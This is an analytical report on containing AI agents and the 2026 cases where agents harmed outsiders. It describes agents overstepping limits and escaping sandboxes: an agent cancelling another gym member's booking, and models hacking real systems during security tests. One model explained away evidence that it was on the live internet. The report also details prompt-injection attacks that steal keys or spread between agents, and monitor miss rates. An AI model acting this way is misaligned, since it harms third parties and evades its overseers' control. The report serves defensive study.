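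Education may be most useful for people who package software for others. The two most widely used MongoDB images with an open address and no login had more than 15,000 downloads each, so correcting both would have made at least 30,000 downloads safer. If each download belonged to a different operator, getting that many operators to act by email would take about 236,000 emails, assuming the emails worked as well as they did after Heartbleed. The comparison is rough because one person can download an image many times, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

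Agents have many such packagers. Cloud companies offer one-click installations, and the Shanghai notice describes a wave of people on social media who install OpenClaw for a fee. The notice warns mainly that some of them may be thieves, but an honest installer who copies the same careless configuration onto hundreds of computers could also do a lot of damage. Teaching the installer would probably be easier than teaching hundreds of customers, because the installer has a business reason to learn the settings and the customers paid to avoid learning them.

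## Containment built into the product

Containment limits what an agent can do even if the operator hasn't read the manual and approves every permission request. Makers build it in layers, and each layer leaves a different gap. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to set up a project. Hidden text in the project's instructions gets the model to issue one shell command that reads the programmer's saved cloud keys and uploads them to an unfamiliar website.

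### The operating-system sandbox

An operating system can start a program under restrictions that the program cannot lift and that also apply to any other program it starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a Claude Code sandbox that works this way. Commands can change files only in the project folder, and their network traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox.

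According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox by default lets commands read files but denies them network access. The programmer's command could therefore open the file of keys, unless the operator had blocked that location, but could not send the keys anywhere. The network limit depends on the limit on changing files, because an agent that could change files elsewhere on the machine could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

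This kind of sandbox adds little delay, and its main drawback is the exceptions it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. The sandbox doesn't protect the project folder. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so a persuasive hidden instruction or a tired operator can still cause a command to run without them.

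Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own internal use, but this figure doesn't measure harm. An operator who answers 100 prompts a day would be left with 16, mostly requests to act outside the sandbox. If one in 1,000 prompts had been for a harmful command, and sandboxing removed only harmless ones, about one in 160 of the remaining prompts would be harmful. That may still be too few to keep operators alert.

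### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a command its own set of files but usually shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The programmer's command could not read any cloud keys unless the user had put them in the selected folder.

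A virtual machine takes longer to start, and it can fail to start. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside one, so a failed start made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent program out and left only its commands running inside, a change it says had little effect on security. The isolation also prevents a company's own security software from monitoring the virtual machine live, though administrators can collect event logs afterwards.

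A container still gives an agent access to whatever is left inside it. On the chatbot platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the container held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and files from one session remained in later ones. The bug-fixing assistant's container could reach cloud storage with copies of other code repositories that used the service. The assistant's developers had assumed that infrastructure safe for ordinary applications would be safe for an agent.

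The assistant also had a list of permitted commands, but the testers got past it because some harmless-looking commands on the list could start other programs. A saved permission for *find* is broad for the same reason.

### Egress control

A proxy that handles every connection can check each destination against a list of approved sites. Claude Code's proxy prompts the user when a site is not yet on the list. This would block the upload of the programmer's stolen keys if the programmer refused the unfamiliar address. A fixed list would block the upload without a prompt, but it would also block a legitimate download from a site that nobody had thought to add.

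Data can leak through an approved site. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a user's file could get Cowork to upload other files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork needs that service to work, so the proxy had to allow connections to it, and the uploads passed the destination check. A new proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

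Approving a site therefore approves everything the agent can do there. An operator who allows a code-sharing site so that the agent can download a library also allows it to publish files there, unless the proxy can distinguish downloads from uploads. Most operators would probably not think of this when they see a familiar name in the list.

### Credentials kept outside

An attacker who takes over an agent can't steal credentials the agent never had. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for Git, the system programmers use to share code. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, including whether the agent is sending its changes to the agreed branch, before attaching the real credential and passing the request on.

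Few home operators could build such a proxy for every service they use. The agent can also still use the account, so a hijacked coding agent could put bad code on the agreed branch without seeing the key. This layer limits how long an attacker keeps access and where else they can use it, but does much less to prevent harm during the session.

### An automatic check of each action

Anthropic describes how Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, handles each one:

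1. Reading files and editing inside the project folder go ahead without a review. So do actions that match the user's narrow permission rules. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost any program.
2. A fast filter looks at every other action and answers only yes or no. It errs towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning about it before it decides.
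4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Hidden text in that material therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence the review. The upload of the cloud keys should fail the review because the programmer never asked for it. A separate check scans incoming material and warns the agent about text that looks like an attack.

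The second review reduces interruptions. The filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together block 0.4%. But the second review also raises the share of dangerous overreach that gets through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a set of changes does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

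The table collects the company's own measurements of auto mode.

| What auto mode missed | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions from real sessions | 17% | 52 actions |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 1,000 attempts |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' prompts | 11% | 1,053 commands |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety company | 12% before fixes, 7% after | Not given |

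The first row is the closest to everyday work, but it reflects only nine misses in a small sample, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The last row shows a better result than a fresh test would, because it includes attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic before the fixes. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode did much worse in an outside stress test, missing 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

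Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers had refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review after auto mode would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. More careful reviewers would raise it further, and Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Two of the company's other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 hidden-instruction attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with all checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the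 company's latest models, so the test provides little evidence of auto mode's value beyond the models' own resistance.

At the 17% miss rate, the hypothetical operator who faced three harmful commands a month would let one through every two months. Anthropic's testers would have approved two or three a month. That is a large improvement, but a fixed boundary would not rely on judgement for the commands it covers.

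### Written rules, command limits and a sandbox compared

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the alternatives side by side. They attacked OpenClaw agents with a message designed to make an agent save it as a standing instruction, act on it after every restart and pass it to other agents. They counted an attack as a success only if the agent did all three.

The first tests used written safety rules of the kind operators copy from community guides. The mildest rules were to be careful and to ask when in doubt. A stricter set added that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data, not instructions. The strictest set also barred the agent from changing its own settings files at a stranger's request. Later tests used a short list of permitted commands and the sandbox, both of which OpenClaw enforces outside the model.

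| Protection | Saved the message | Acted on it | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| General caution | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 55% |
| Data kept apart from instructions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 53% |
| Settings files protected by a rule | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 37% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
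| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strictest rules often failed because the agent read them in the same file as the attacker's text. It treated both as equally authoritative and tended to follow the more concrete one, usually the attacker's.

Command restrictions reduced the last column to zero but didn't remove the attack. OpenClaw saves changes to its instruction file through a separate file tool, so limits on shell commands didn't apply to those changes. The agents kept the message and continued to spread it. If an operator later loosened the command list for another task, the saved instruction could start to work.

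With the sandbox on, the agent's changes went into a temporary copy of the files, which disappeared at the end of the session, so nothing remained to act on or pass on. That should hold for any model and any wording, as long as the agent can't make lasting changes to the instruction file. An operator who gives the sandbox lasting write access to the folder that holds this file, perhaps so that the agent can remember things, would probably lose the protection. Anthropic warns of the same problem in its own products, where an instruction planted in saved memory or a shared folder is loaded again each time the agent starts.

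The experiment was small, with 180 trials of each protection (nine variants of the attack on four models, five times each). The 55% and 53% results are about three trials apart, which doesn't show that the second set of rules improved on the first. The drop to 37% is too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues tested one family of attack with fixed wording and didn't rewrite it to get around the defences. An attack that steals a password within a single session would not need to save anything. They also didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the sandbox broke.

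### Coverage times effect

The strongest written rules cut the success rate from 65% to 37%, a relative reduction of about 43%. Zhang and colleagues found such rules in fewer than 5 of 393 community templates, though elsewhere in the paper they report finding none. The table combines the effects with the coverage they found, and its last row is invented.

| Protection | Effect on this attack | Coverage | Reduction |
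|---|---|---|---|
| General caution | 15% | At most 45% of templates | At most 7% |
| Strongest written rules | 43% | At most 1% of templates | At most 0.4% |
| Sandbox, as found | 100% | None of 82 configuration files | 0% |
| Sandbox on by default, half of operators switch it off | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The first row is a high estimate because it counts every template with any security wording as containing the tested rules. The coverage figures are rough, for the reasons given earlier. Still, even if one operator in 20 uses the sandbox, it would cut successful attacks by only 5%, compared with 50% if it were on by default and half the operators removed it.

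The rule also treats each deployment separately, which is wrong for an attack that spreads between agents. A sandbox that keeps an agent from being infected also protects its neighbours, because the agent can't pass the attack on. Zhang and colleagues model an outbreak and assume that every infected agent meets five others in each round of contacts. If the attack succeeds 65% of the time and owners clean half of the infected agents in each round, the modelled outbreak dies out once about 69% of agents have a perfect sandbox. If owners clean only one in 20, 98% of agents need one. Fast cleaning could therefore make up for many agents not having a sandbox.

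Anthropic's default for Claude Code fits the same arithmetic. The tool's sandbox started as an option that users turn on with a command, while auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. Auto mode catches less than a sandbox but needs no set-up. If it ran in 60% of sessions and caught 83% of harmful actions there, it would stop about half of them overall. A perfect sandbox would have to run in half of all sessions to do as well. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one, so users would ideally have both.

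### Flaws in the boundary

A sandbox can have faults, like any software. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code from an untrusted project run before the user had answered whether they trusted the folder. Claude Code read the project's settings while starting, and those settings could contain commands. Neither a careful user nor a good warning could have prevented this, because the code ran before the warning appeared. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading those settings.

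The company's general lesson is that the parts its engineers wrote failed, while standard parts such as the virtual machine software and the operating system's own restrictions held. This is one company's account of the faults it knows about, but it is plausible because the standard parts have faced determined attackers for much longer than agents have existed. A small project that writes its own sandbox will probably get worse results than one that uses an established sandbox.

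A model can also try to escape its sandbox without any attacker involved. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task, and models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of a restricted environment, as The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) recounts. Stronger models will presumably find more ways out, so a sandbox that contained earlier models may need to be tested again with each new one.

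Even a flawless sandbox protects against only some kinds of attack. Most of the attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried still worked on NemoClaw, despite its restricted container.

### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian company, was trying out OpenClaw with one of Anthropic's Claude models to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The Indian Express reports that the agent found a weakness in the gym's booking software and reserved places well before booking opened. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waiting list, he asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's place, and removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to undo this, but it couldn't.

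According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*, the booking site showed members its limits but did not enforce them on the server, and nothing checked whether a cancellation came from the member who held the place. Bird then had the agent report the flaw to the software's supplier. ASD (2026), the Australian signals agency, treated the episode as an example of an agent reaching its goal in a way the user had not approved.

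Most of the layers would not have prevented this. A sandbox or virtual machine would have made no difference, because the agent didn't need to access any files on Bird's computer. An egress list would have had to include the booking site. A proxy could have kept Bird's gym password from the agent, but it would have attached the password to the cancellation request as well as to the booking requests.

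An automatic check had a better chance of stopping the cancellation. Auto mode's rules cover changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create, and Bird had only asked a question. But the reviewing model doesn't receive what a website sends back, so it might not have been able to tell whose reservation the agent was cancelling. It would then have had to block the action just because Bird had never mentioned that reservation, and nobody has reported testing whether it would.

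The overreach recurred in testing. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) summarises an experiment in which the security company Aikido built a booking site with the same weaknesses. The agent got past the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's confirmed booking in two. Ten runs on a site built to be vulnerable can't show how often this happens on real websites, but they suggest that bending a rule is much more common than harming another person.

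Narrower access would have been more useful than stronger isolation. If the agent's booking tool could only reserve classes on open dates and cancel Bird's own places, the agent could not have removed anyone else. Building such a tool for every small website is more work than most operators will do. The gym's supplier could protect all members with one server check that a booking belongs to the account cancelling it, which would stop dishonest people as well as agents.

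### What operators still decide

Some of this evidence favours the view that containment makes education unnecessary. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, which the employee did. Among routine steps, the prompt told the agent to send out stored cloud credentials, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the agent's own user, so there was little to mark it as suspicious. If an employee of an AI company can be tricked this way, a yearly course is unlikely to protect everyone else. A block on unapproved addresses would have stopped the upload in every run.

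Anthropic drew a similar conclusion when it designed Cowork. Office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, so the product enforces a boundary that does not depend on their judgement.

But the user sets part of that boundary. In Cowork, the user picks the folder the agent can see, and Cowork can open it for reading only, reading and writing, or writing without deleting. A person who shares a folder of copies for reading only risks very little. If someone shares all their documents with full access, including a list of passwords, the virtual machine doesn't protect those files, because the agent can reach them from inside it. Users can also connect mail and other accounts. Add-ons that run on the user's own computer work outside the virtual machine, and Anthropic lets users and administrators choose which ones to use.

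Operators still choose what goes inside the containment, so they still need education, but less than before. They have to decide which files and accounts the agent needs, instead of recognising a dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones. They can make that decision without knowing any commands, by asking what they could bear to lose or see published. They rarely have to make it, so a short written guide could help.

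Makers can further reduce the user's work by starting each user with an empty shared folder that the agent can't delete from, so that even a careless user has to act to increase the risk. None of this would have helped with the gym booking, because Bird worked in AI and had given the agent only the access the errand required.

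## The misconfigured test environments of 2026

Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, tests the hacking ability of new AI models before their developers release them. It has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Few operators know more about what agents can do, yet in 2026 four large AI developers disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems during Irregular's tests, because machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet.

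Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated company's computers to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's models ran without the filters that normally block misuse, because the aim was to measure what the models could do without that filtering. Isolation of the test environment was therefore the main protection for everyone outside it.

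### Four companies and one testing firm

Anthropic started looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its models. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. Other companies then made disclosures.

The table lists the incidents that the companies or the press have linked to Irregular. In each one, Irregular ran the environment, and the model could reach the internet even though the test was meant to be offline.

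| Disclosed in 2026 | Model | Fault | Time unnoticed | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Open connection; invented target shared a real company's name | Up to nearly four months | One company, which lost credentials and several hundred rows of live data |
| July 30 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Open connection | Up to nearly four months | 15 outside systems, including one at a security company whose database the model entered |
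| July 30 | An Anthropic research model | Open connection | Up to nearly four months | One company |
| August 4 | An OpenAI model | Open connection; invented target shared a real website's name | Not given | One website |
| Early August | A Meta model | Open connection | Not given | One company |
| September | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Open connection | From January to at least August | At least one outside organisation |
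| By November | A Google model | Open connection | Not given | Not given |

"Nearly four months" is an upper limit, because Anthropic dates the earliest of its first three incidents to April but doesn't give a date for each. The OpenAI row is based on OpenAI (2026); Irregular told the company about its case on July 29. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported Meta's confirmation. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* mentions Google's case without giving details.

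Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the company came across a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations affected by the July cases, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

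### The open connection and the invented name

The open connection was a more serious fault than the matching name. An isolated network would have made a matching name harmless, and at least two of Anthropic's incidents happened without one.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames the match on human oversight, adds that the real domain was not widely known, and warns that people constantly register new ones. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that these are three different causes and only one can be responsible. The cause matters because Irregular plans to recheck names before each run. Rechecking would catch a domain that someone registered after the exercise was written, but it would catch an obscure older one only if the new check were more thorough than the first.

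Irregular attributes the disclosed incidents to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. A network setting shared by several scenarios could explain the difference, though neither company has confirmed this. Models from different customers attacked the same real domain, so one tester's mistake affected several developers, much as an unsafe container image affects everyone who downloads it.

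Two other events that summer had different causes. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access during a test, and ComplexDiscovery reports that the models took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models exploited unknown flaws to escape a restricted environment and get into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Irregular stressed that its own case was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

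The models' behavior contributed too. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation after closer study. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and it kept attacking in many replays where Anthropic made the evidence clearer. Anthropic still believes that configuring the environments correctly, so that they were offline, would have prevented all four incidents.

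### How specialists missed it

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said at a Bloomberg event that human error and time pressure were to blame, and that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended". Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulated attacks. Some of its tests need internet access to be realistic, so the correct setting varies between tests. Isolation apparently depended on someone getting that setting right each time.

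The mistake was also easy to miss because an exercise runs just as well with an open connection. Most models stayed inside the simulation, and those that left usually did so after hundreds of steps.

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular, both expert companies, knew the internet connection was open, and attributes the error to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic's prompt stated that the models had no internet access, which would have reassured anyone who read it. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked the connection.

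Anthropic and Irregular both had the skill to find the fault, but no procedure that required them to check isolation before each test. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look, and Lahav described the repair as "very straightforward". He also said that Irregular fixed the problem on the day everything happened, but he must have meant the day it was discovered, since the first known break-in was in January.

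METR also made a smaller mistake. It reports that it left one entry point to its systems exposed, and that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through it (METR, 2026).

The Irregular cases are strong evidence that expertise can't replace an enforced default, because the people involved understood the danger and still left the connection open. The cases don't show that experts make as many mistakes as beginners. Security testers run thousands of simulations with models they have told to attack, so a single wrong setting has far more chances to cause harm than it would on a home computer. We also don't know how many other testers set up their environments correctly.

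### What each lever would have changed

Nobody has repeated the tests with the missing controls in place, so the effects described here are inferences from the companies' accounts.

Refusing outbound traffic by default would probably have prevented every incident in the table, mainly because it makes mistakes visible. Forgetting to close the connection on a machine that starts online breaks nothing, so nobody investigates. If the machine starts offline, a test that needs the connection fails, and staff notice that they forgot to open it. The default could still have failed if staff had opened the connection for one test and reused the machine for another. An isolated environment may also need a connection to the model's own service, which could have flaws.

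Before each run, a script on the test machine could try to contact an outside address and let the run start only if the attempt fails. The check would take a few seconds, while Anthropic's seven harmful runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. It would probably have caught the open connection in the Opus 4.7 test, where the model's container had direct internet access. But Mythos 5 got online using credentials it found during the exercise, and a script that checked only the starting machine might have missed that route. A reliable check would have to cover every machine and account the model could reach.

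A written agreement on who checks isolation would have dealt with the misunderstanding between the companies. On its own it is probably the weakest of these measures, because the person responsible can still make a mistake under a deadline. It would be stronger if the tester had to send the customer the connection test result before starting.

An agreement could also require the tester to record each run's configuration. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, asks whether a tester that discovers a faulty set-up months later can tell customers which of their runs used it. With such a record, Anthropic might have found the January break-in in July, though the record would not have prevented it.

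The model provider could have monitored the tests more closely. An ordinary provider sees little of an agent's surroundings, but Anthropic had written the prompt, knew that the test should be offline and could read the transcripts. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample was unlikely to catch something this rare. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, its chance of picking at least one of the six harmful ones would have been:

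**1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6%**

Even a 10% sample would have missed all six about half the time.

Monitoring every run is difficult, as Irregular says in its own defence, because hacking tests are full of behavior that would normally set off an alarm. But a monitor for an offline test could be simpler, because any reply from the public internet would show that the isolation had failed, whatever the model was doing. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after its July test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

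Anthropic later tried several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the targets as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. This result supports auto mode's design, which withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer.

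After the incidents, Anthropic built a blocking monitor that reliably caught these behaviors. The company designed it with such cases in mind, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Better instructions would have been less dependable than any technical limit. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns had passed since the reminder.

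### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused its outside security tests and, briefly, its internal ones. It had resumed both by the end of August, with new rules described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admits there that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the following:

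- The environment has no internet access by default and connects only to the model's own service, with the access keys kept outside.
- The tester verifies the isolation before each evaluation, and has the model look for ways out under close supervision.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, since a model with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.
- The prompt forbids internet access instead of claiming that there is none.
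- A monitor watches each run live, alerts a person and ends the run if the model leaves the permitted area.

The first rule makes safety the default, and the second would catch a machine where someone had changed that default. The fourth removes a claim that may be false. If the internet connection is open by mistake, telling the model that it doesn't exist makes the model more likely to treat real systems as simulated, whereas an instruction not to use it still applies. Tests that need the internet are still possible, but Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

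These rules also settle much of who is responsible for what. The tester has to isolate the environment, verify it and watch the runs, while the provider sets the conditions for access to its model. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible. But its published rules don't require testers to send it proof of each check, so it may still have to trust that they did the checks.

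Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is expanding its manual checks, setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and planning a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers. It also promised a white paper on safe testing. Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", and criticised the lack of dates, named owners and criteria for verifying the improvements.

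In early August, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with Irregular while they investigated, and that only a small number of organisations can do such advanced tests. A developer unhappy with one tester's precautions therefore has few alternatives, which gives it more reason to insist on rules for all testers.

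### Why the cases give no rate

Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were harmful, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a compatible rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Neither figure measures the risk of an open connection, because neither company has published how many runs had one. If only 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had an open connection, the six harmful runs would be 0.6% of them, about 140 times the overall rate.

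Anthropic's wider search would give a very different rate, about one in 69 million (seven harmful runs in 481 million transcripts), but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with Irregular's tests.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's cases could count as seven runs, four incidents or, on Irregular's account, one underlying mistake. The four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same target in the same exercise, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. In August, Irregular declined to say whether other customers had been affected, and Google's case became public later. METR reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but did not say how many runs it had scanned.

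Counting only break-ins would understate how often testers misconfigure environments. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found various faulty sandbox settings that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox. The break-in rate for models told to attack, with their usual safeguards off, would also be a poor guide to how an assistant that manages someone's calendar would behave.

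METR may be able to supply some of the missing figures. It has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened. On October 15, Anthropic also announced that six METR employees had received access comparable to its own risk assessors'. They can publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The most useful figures would be how many test environments should have been offline, how many of those were online, and how many runs took place in each group. With those, METR could estimate how often specialists leave a connection open and how often a model then uses it to do harm.
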